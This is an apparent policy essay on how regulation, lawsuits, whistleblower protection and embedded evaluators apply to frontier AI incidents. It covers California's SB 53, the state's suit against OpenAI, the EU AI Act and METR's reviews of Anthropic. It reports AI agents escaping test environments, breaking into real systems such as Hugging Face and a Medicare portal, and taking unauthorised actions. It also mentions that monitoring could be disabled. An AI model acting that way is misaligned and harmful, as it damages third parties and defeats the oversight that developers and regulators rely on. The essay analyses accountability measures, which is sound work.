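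The last row depends on whether breaking out through a software flaw counts as deception, and on whether a hacking test is "designed to elicit" an escape. OpenAI had told the agents to hack, but not to leave the test environment. A cautious company would have reported the breach anyway, but the law has a gap, because a company that preferred silence would have had a respectable legal argument for it.

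The Australian case shows another gap, which is that the rules may not require a developer to tell the victim. Information Age reported that an OpenAI agent got into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, in June 2026, and that the Australian government didn't hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Even if this had been a critical safety incident under SB 53, the law would have required OpenAI to notify California's emergency office, not the victim. The office would then have kept the report confidential, apart from anonymous totals in a yearly summary. Data-breach laws don't fill this gap well either, because they generally require notice from whoever holds the data, who may not know about the break-in. The delay therefore doesn't show that OpenAI missed a legal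 deadline.

In August, a year after lobbying against SB 53, OpenAI asked California to toughen part of the law by requiring developers to monitor models for dangerous behaviour during training and testing. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quoted Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company and thought the proposal might well both improve safety and burden smaller competitors. Whatever OpenAI's motives, the proposal covers the stage at which its agents escaped.

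### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI in November 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of testing models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It alleges that OpenAI had assured the public these tests were strictly controlled, that it failed to follow its own internal policies, and that it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. It also says that OpenAI obstructed the state's investigation by answering subpoenas with public material and a few dozen redacted messages.

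The state says OpenAI recently admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. By mid-October the company had published 19 cases of misbehaviour, by Fortune's count. The two figures may not measure the same thing, since many losses of control could have been brief and harmless, but they suggest that the public record is far from complete.

OpenAI's public statements before the suit suggest its likely defence. In July a spokesperson called the breach "an unprecedented incident", and in its technical report the company appealed to hindsight when discussing the early warning signs. The attorney general calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The state's best evidence on this point is that staff found the agents' message board in June, which shows what OpenAI knew beforehand. The two sides also seem to differ on how the company found out. The state says OpenAI claims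 to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, while the technical report describes an alert from a monitoring tool.

SB 53 is not among the laws on the complaint's title page. The state relies on two much older and more general ones:

- **The unfair competition law** bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It covers the claim that OpenAI misled customers and the public about its safeguards.
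- **Public nuisance law** lets the state act against something that endangers or disturbs a considerable number of people. A court can order whoever is responsible to remove the danger, which lawyers call abatement.

SB 53 could still come into the case indirectly, though the case can succeed without it. Under the unfair competition law, the state can treat a breach of another law as an unlawful business practice, and the claim that OpenAI ignored its own policies resembles a breach of SB 53's duty to follow a framework.

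The attorney general hasn't explained the choice, but the older laws have clear advantages. To use SB 53, the state would have to prove which document was binding, what its hedged wording meant, and perhaps that a break-in with no injuries was a critical safety incident. SB 53's penalty clause also allows only financial penalties, while the older laws let a judge order changes to how OpenAI tests its models.

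The nuisance claim is the less certain of the two. In 2017 a California appeals court held paint companies liable for creating a public nuisance by promoting lead paint for homes while knowing it was dangerous. But in 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million nuisance judgment over opioids, partly because it didn't want to extend nuisance law to the sale of products. OpenAI could argue that it has since fixed its test environment and that a series of separate break-ins isn't a continuing nuisance. The state would probably respond by pointing to the 80 incidents.

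### How large are the fines?

The maximum penalty under the unfair competition law is $2,500 per violation, which seems small compared with SB 53's $1 million. The EU can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was reportedly about $13 billion, so 3% would be about $390 million.

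| Law | Maximum fine | Violations needed to reach $390 million |
|---|---|---|
| California's unfair competition law | $2,500 per violation | 156,000 |
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 390 |
| EU AI Act | 3% of turnover or €15 million | 1 |

In 2025, OpenAI took in about $1 million every 40 minutes. A single $1 million penalty under SB 53 would therefore deter it only from violations that gain it very little. The Midas Project's September complaint, if upheld, would lead to perhaps $3 million in penalties.

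The $2,500 penalty applies to each violation, and courts can count each misleading message or each affected customer as a violation, so the total could be much larger. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 per violation, under this law and a companion law on false advertising. OpenAI would owe at most $200,000 if a judge counted only the 80 losses of control, but up to $500 million if the judge counted 200,000 Californian customers who had relied on false assurances.

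The EU's maximum fine rises with a company's revenue, and AI developers' revenue has grown very quickly. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined revenue of $100 billion a year, by the writer Benjamin Todd's count. At that rate, fines of 3% would total $3 billion. But regulators seldom impose the maximum, and they must show that the law applied before they can impose any fine.

### Europe's exemption for research

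Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and impose fines. Developers write their own safety frameworks under the EU's code of practice, but the Commission can judge whether those frameworks are adequate, a power California lacks under SB 53.

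However, the Act doesn't apply to "research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market. Lawmakers wanted to spare laboratories from complying with product rules for every experiment. Some lawyers argue that the exemption also covers the tests from which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models escaped. But the Commission holds that a test loses the exemption once it affects the EU market.

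The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, which helps the Commission. OpenAI could answer that it never planned a real-world test and that its agents left a closed one. But it would be odd if a developer had fewer duties when its agents escaped a closed test by accident than when it ran the same test openly. The effects also reached Europe, since one of the sites the agents hijacked was German.

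OpenAI's argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, and Sol had only just come out when OpenAI disclosed the breach. If Sol was already on the EU market when the attack began on 11 July, further testing of it was no longer testing before release. The exemption for such testing fits the other model better because it was unreleased. OpenAI can also point out that the breach happened about three weeks before the Commission could fine anyone, so the Commission might have to rely on something that continued into August, such as inadequate safeguards or a late report.

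By mid-October the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web. On 4 December Reuters carried a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both as soon as that month. An investigation would not itself establish that either company had broken the law, and the companies could challenge any decision in the EU's courts. Until a court rules, the research exemption is a plausible loophole. If the companies' reading of it is correct, a developer could avoid most of the Act's duties by not releasing its newest models, during the stage when they are least understood.

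### A voluntary accord and federal pre-emption

The United States has no comparable federal law. In September 2026 leading AI developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House. They agreed "to establish standards and best practices to improve the safety of their systems", according to a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. The standards therefore still had to be written, and a company doesn't break the law by ignoring a voluntary agreement. The accord might still have some legal effect. California's case rests partly on what OpenAI told the public about its safeguards, and a company that falsely tells the public it follows the accord's standards could face a similar claim.

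Federal politicians have also tried to stop states from regulating AI. A 2025 budget bill included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so the task force has to persuade judges that the law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. Congress could override state laws directly.

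Not all AI companies want broad federal pre-emption of state laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed it in his November 2026 essay on slowing AI development, as thezvi noted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A single national law could be better than fifty different ones if it were at least as strict, because developers would have fewer definitions to exploit. The danger is that Congress overrides the state laws and puts little in their place.

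SB 53 already defers to the federal government. It doesn't apply where federal law overrides it, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. California can also let companies meet the incident-reporting duty by following a federal standard that is at least as strict. The contract exception could matter if the government buys more AI, because contract terms that the public may never see might determine which safety duties a developer still has. A federal ban on state AI laws would be less likely to block the state's lawsuit than SB 53, because the lawsuit relies on statutes that apply to every business. But a ban could still block the lawsuit if Congress barred states from using any law to control how companies develop AI.

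## What would make a safety warning harder to override?

If The New York Times's account is right, two OpenAI employees told executives that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly, and the executives replied that testing had to go ahead on schedule. Nothing in SB 53 would have made the executives wait. The outcome might have been different if someone who wasn't responsible for the schedule had had the power to pause the tests, or if an outsider had seen the e-mails. Other industries have tried both remedies, along with legal protection for whistleblowers and independent accident investigation.

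### Stop authority and written dissent

Suppose the battery company lets its test engineer hold any release for three days. After that, the executive can still ship the packs, but only after signing a written answer to the objection. At the earlier example's rate of €600,000 for a three-week delay, the pause would cost about €86,000. The engineer would no longer have to prove a fire hazard to get an answer, and the executive would have to give a reason before knowing the outcome.

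Barkett and colleagues recommend something similar for AI developers. They want safety teams to be able to delay or halt a release even if the managers under pressure to ship disagree. They also want companies to document safety objections, answer them in writing and pass them up a separate reporting chain.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board told NASA to create an independent technical authority that would control the technical requirements and decide on every waiver. Headquarters would fund it, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. NASA set one up and reorganised it in 2006. That June, the agency's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, opposed launching the shuttle Discovery because foam could still come off part of the fuel tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, and Discovery flew safely in July.

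Griffin's override was very different from Challenger's because he, as head of the agency, heard the whole objection and made the decision himself. He explained publicly that if foam damaged the shuttle, the crew could wait on the space station for rescue, so the danger was mainly to the vehicle. Scolese and O'Connor accepted that point and didn't appeal. The safe flight doesn't prove Griffin right, and NASA was under close scrutiny three years after Columbia. But the reform seems to have helped without giving safety officials a veto, because it moved the decision up to someone who had to answer for it.

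The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a more formal procedure, in which an employee who disagrees with one of its technical positions can file a "differing professional opinion". A panel reviews the opinion, a senior manager replies in writing, and the employee can appeal. Michael Peck, a former resident inspector at California's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, used the procedure in 2013. He argued that the plant should shut down until its owner showed that it could withstand an earthquake on nearby faults. The NRC rejected his argument in 2014, and then his appeal.

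Joram Hopenfeld, an NRC engineer, did a little better with his concerns about cracked tubes in steam generators. In 2001 an advisory committee agreed that some of his concerns needed more work, but he had first raised them in the early 1990s. Both men at least got a reasoned answer, whereas the Rogers Commission found no reply to Leon Ray's memos about the shuttle's booster joints.

The procedure hasn't removed the fear of punishment. In a 2018 internal NRC study of reprisals, some employees who had filed objections said their careers had suffered. People who lose an argument may see retaliation where there was none, but colleagues who hear their stories may still decide not to file.

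At OpenAI, a committee of the board can delay a release until the company has dealt with safety concerns. The committee can use this power only if it hears about the concerns, and OpenAI's incident leaders went weeks without knowing about the agents' message board. The power also applies to releases, while the Hugging Face breach happened during testing.

In Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin of Encode objects that Anthropic abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. He also pointed out that Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but didn't make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use for hacking. A company can therefore hold back without a binding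 rule, but its safety staff then depend on its leaders remaining willing to do so.

### Whistleblower protection

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower law wasn't enough, because it focuses on illegal activity and many of the risks they worried about weren't yet regulated. Newer laws partly fill this gap.

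| Law | Who it protects | Does it cover danger that breaks no law? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Yes, if the danger is specific, substantial and comes from a catastrophic risk | In force since January 2026 |
| EU Whistleblower Directive, applied to the AI Act | Employees, contractors, former staff and others | Only if the conduct defeats the purpose of an EU rule | Covers the AI Act since 2 August 2026 |
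| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US federal bill) | Current and former employees and contractors | Yes, if the company fails to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger | Introduced in May 2025, but doesn't appear to have become law |

SB 53 protects reports to California's attorney general, to a federal authority, or to someone inside the company who can investigate. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel for reports and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

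But the harm at Hugging Face was far below the law's high threshold for a catastrophic risk, so an employee who had predicted the breach exactly might have had no protection under this part of the law. The employee could have said instead that OpenAI was breaking its safety framework, but that would have reopened the arguments about what the framework requires.

SB 53 also leaves out conversations with outside evaluators. Tomek Korbak links his dismissal in October to his contacts with METR, which the law would probably not have covered because METR is neither a public authority nor part of OpenAI.

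EU law treats conduct that defeats a rule's purpose as a breach, and this includes creative compliance. The European Commission's AI Office opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025. However, if the AI Act's research exemption covers tests on unreleased models, employees who warn about those tests may lose legal protection.

The federal bill would best suit warnings like Boisjoly's, because its test is whether the company responded properly to a danger, not whether the company broke a law. The bill has sponsors from both parties.

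Even a well-drafted law mostly helps after the event. OSHA never began investigating David Lochridge's complaint about OceanGate, and the company sued him in the meantime. In a 2010 study of 216 alleged corporate frauds in the United States, the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales found that 82% of the named employees who exposed one said they were fired, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. Those employees had publicly accused their employers of fraud, so the figure probably overstates the risk of giving an ordinary internal warning.

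The same study found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare and 14% elsewhere. In healthcare, whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers. None of the three AI measures offers a reward like this, and one would be hard to design because a warning that prevents an accident leaves no money to recover.

### Evaluators inside the company

Since October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to let outsiders work on their premises. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* sets out the main terms. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* explains that the company signed agreements with METR and three other groups in November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards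 Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe the terms for two of these groups in some detail.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size and length | Six people, ongoing | Six people, four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | About the same as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except for customer data, privileged legal material and model architecture | Agreed questions, models and periods | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts |
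| Publication | Anthropic has no veto over findings | Two reports with Apollo's own conclusions | Transluce controls its report, but can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Narrow categories, which METR can dispute in public | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the remaining two projects. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

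OpenAI's terms are narrower than Anthropic's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the pilots fall short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's pledge to match Anthropic's employee-level access. Transluce agrees that its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

For someone whose warning managers have ignored, the evaluators' access to staff matters most. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reported that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks. At OpenAI, Apollo can suggest whom it wants to meet, but the company selects the employees, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo also can't publish what they say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can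 establish it independently. An executive who had dismissed a warning could exclude its author from the meetings. Apollo's only recourse would be to tell the public that OpenAI had refused to confirm something.

OpenAI's arrangement with Transluce has one advantage over an ordinary audit, which is that the board's Safety and Security Committee will receive the unredacted report. Transluce must first take any dispute to its contact at OpenAI, but it can raise concerns directly with the committee if the normal steps aren't enough. Downs recommended this sort of route around the middle layers. The people who can delay a release could then learn about problems that executives would rather handle quietly.

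Anthropic and OpenAI both chose their evaluators, and both reportedly wanted tighter control than they now have. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express, cited two people who said the companies were seeking strict control over publication as late as 5 October. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports.

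Who pays the evaluators is another concern, since auditors in Gujarat reported more honestly once factories no longer chose and paid them. METR and Transluce take no payment from the companies for this work, though they use computing resources the companies provide. But Anthropic will directly pay Accenture, another of its evaluators, and the two already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out.

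*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes mandatory disclosure of such ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor. It also proposes an official body to supervise the auditors, like the one that oversees company accountants in the United States. In January 2026, the paper placed the best existing practice on the lowest of four levels of assurance. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, which the paper judged not yet feasible.

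### What METR found at Anthropic

METR was already reviewing Anthropic's risk reports before its team moved in. In May, METR (2026) judged that the company's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated AI research. One problem was a staff survey that METR thought provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

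In October, METR staff members Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the August report's section on misalignment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought this was mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

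Jurkovic and colleagues also came to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested, because of examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. Anthropic had publicly admitted that its monitoring missed some of its agents' activity and could be disabled in simple ways, but it kept the details confidential. It had a good reason, since a published list could help a person or a model evade the monitoring. However, outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement of how serious the weaknesses are.

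The October reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report and weren't embedded at the company. Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing. METR had much more evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on about eleven weeks of access to internal data and interviews with employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR attributed much of the increase to help from AI.

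METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low. But METR thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Anthropic's public report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared this with the private version, which gave a central estimate just below two and conceded that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator. The public wording was defensible, but it left out the uncertainty, much as uncertainty was lost between Columbia's engineers and NASA's senior managers. METR couldn't have discovered this without access to the private version.

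Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check, but said publishing the details could show others how to go faster. Some such secrecy may be unavoidable, but it makes publicity a weaker check on the company. McCandlish also said this work was separate from the embedded arrangement, so it isn't a test of the new, narrower redaction terms.

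Preparing for an outside review can reveal problems too. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff found a fourth incident in transcripts the search had missed, while assembling material for METR. Nothing published so far shows that METR's findings made Anthropic delay or stop a model.

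### Are they like bank examiners?

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, though it concedes the parallel is imperfect. The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 makes the comparison less reassuring. The bank had bought long-term bonds that lost value as interest rates rose, and depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion in a single day.

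The Federal Reserve's review, led by its vice chair Michael Barr and published that April, found that supervisors had seen many of the bank's weaknesses but hadn't forced it to fix them. The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as its peers. Supervisors were preparing an enforcement agreement but hadn't issued it. Some told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to have stronger proof before reaching a conclusion. Barr favoured stricter regulation and was writing after the collapse, so the review may make the warning signs look clearer than they were, although the number of open findings was on record before the bank failed.

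Those supervisors had legal powers that METR lacks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges also thinks METR is understaffed and not independent enough, and quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees. Jacob Krell, a security executive quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, called the arrangement a real step but said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He noted that large banks get teams of examiners whose staff rotate.

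METR has one advantage over a bank examiner in that it can publish its findings. US law keeps bank supervisors' findings confidential, so depositors didn't learn of Silicon Valley Bank's 31 open problems until the bank had failed. Anthropic could dismiss METR, but it would have to do so publicly. The publicity might deter a company that cares about its reputation, though it is a weaker threat than an order to stop.

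### Independent investigation and confidential reporting

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the Alaska Airlines door plug, can't fine anyone or write rules. It has been independent of the Transportation Department since 1975, so it can freely criticise the FAA as well as manufacturers. US law also bars people from using the board's findings on cause in a lawsuit for damages, so a company has somewhat less to lose by cooperating.

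Aviation has a separate system for reporting near-accidents. TWA 514, the flight whose first officer complained about the "altitude jumping around", hit a hill near Washington in December 1974. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's. The FAA began collecting reports of near-accidents in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA took over the following year, running what became the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

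NASA removes identifying details from each aviation safety report before sharing the lesson. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, although accidents and crimes don't qualify. Because reporting is voluntary, the reports can't be used to measure how common a hazard is.

AI has no real equivalent of either institution. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, documented the Hugging Face breach, but they had no legal right to OpenAI's records. In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute published its own report on a test in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. Such actions occurred in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Because the institute published its report, the public heard about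 the problem from someone other than the developer. But the institute was also examining its own decisions, since it had deliberately switched on internet access for the test.

California's attorney general can issue subpoenas, but he is also suing OpenAI, so the company has a reason to disclose as little as possible. An investigator modelled on the NTSB would need the same power to demand records, without being the company's opponent in court. Barkett and colleagues recommend both such an investigator and an anonymous, no-fault reporting system.

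A reporting system might have been useful on 27 June, when OpenAI's on-call staff found the message board and let the test continue, because other developers could then have checked their own servers. But anonymity would be harder to protect than in aviation. Thousands of pilots fly the same aircraft, while perhaps a dozen people work on a particular test of an unreleased model, so their employer could easily guess who had written a report.

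### Amodei's proposals and the objections

In his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei, who opposes a general pause, proposed making several of these voluntary arrangements compulsory. Frontier developers would have to carry out risk assessments, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside the company. The government could block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

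A law of this kind would answer Gyges' point about revocable access, because a company couldn't send away an evaluator it disliked. The power to block training would put the authority to stop it outside the company. The wait would give people time to make their case. Thiokol's engineers had one evening, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests two days after finding that someone had taken over its server. But the wait would do little good if nobody used it for testing, or if nobody could act on the results.

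Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". Stigler's theory gives some grounds for suspicion, because established developers can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than new competitors. Lighter duties for small companies, as in SB 53, would reduce the problem. Under Carpenter and Moss's stricter test, Sacks would also have to show that the plan departs from the public interest.

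Calvin criticised Anthropic's own lobbying, saying that a draft bill the company shared with Congress would override significant parts of state law and make it very hard for the government to block a developer's models. According to Mowshowitz's summary of his reply, Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the matter better.

A compulsory wait would also delay whatever good the next model might do, and developers in countries without the rule could use the time to catch up. The harm done by a false alarm depends heavily on the remedy. Pausing one test for three days disrupts so little that staff can be wrong often, but officials who mistakenly block a whole training run may hesitate next time. It would help if developers published how often staff used their authority to stop work and what those stops uncovered.

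David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before resigning in October 2026. According to Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he argued that the problem goes deeper than specific rules or new laws and that companies need to change their culture. The NRC's experience partly supports this view, because employees who fear for their careers may not use even a good procedure. But rules can also change what people feel free to say. Griffin's two officials could openly oppose a launch partly because their jobs required them to give a separate opinion.

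Recording every doubt could make people less frank. Boeing employees' private messages ended up in a congressional report, and California wants messages from OpenAI. Staff who expect a prosecutor to read their objections may move the discussion to phone calls, or protect themselves by filing dozens of minor objections, which would bury the serious one. A 2005 US law partly addresses this problem for hospitals by keeping certain safety reports out of most lawsuits. AI developers could treat early, tentative worries the same way and require a signed record only when someone formally objects and a manager decides to go ahead. The protection would have to exclude the underlying test results, or a company could hide a known danger by putting it in a safety report.
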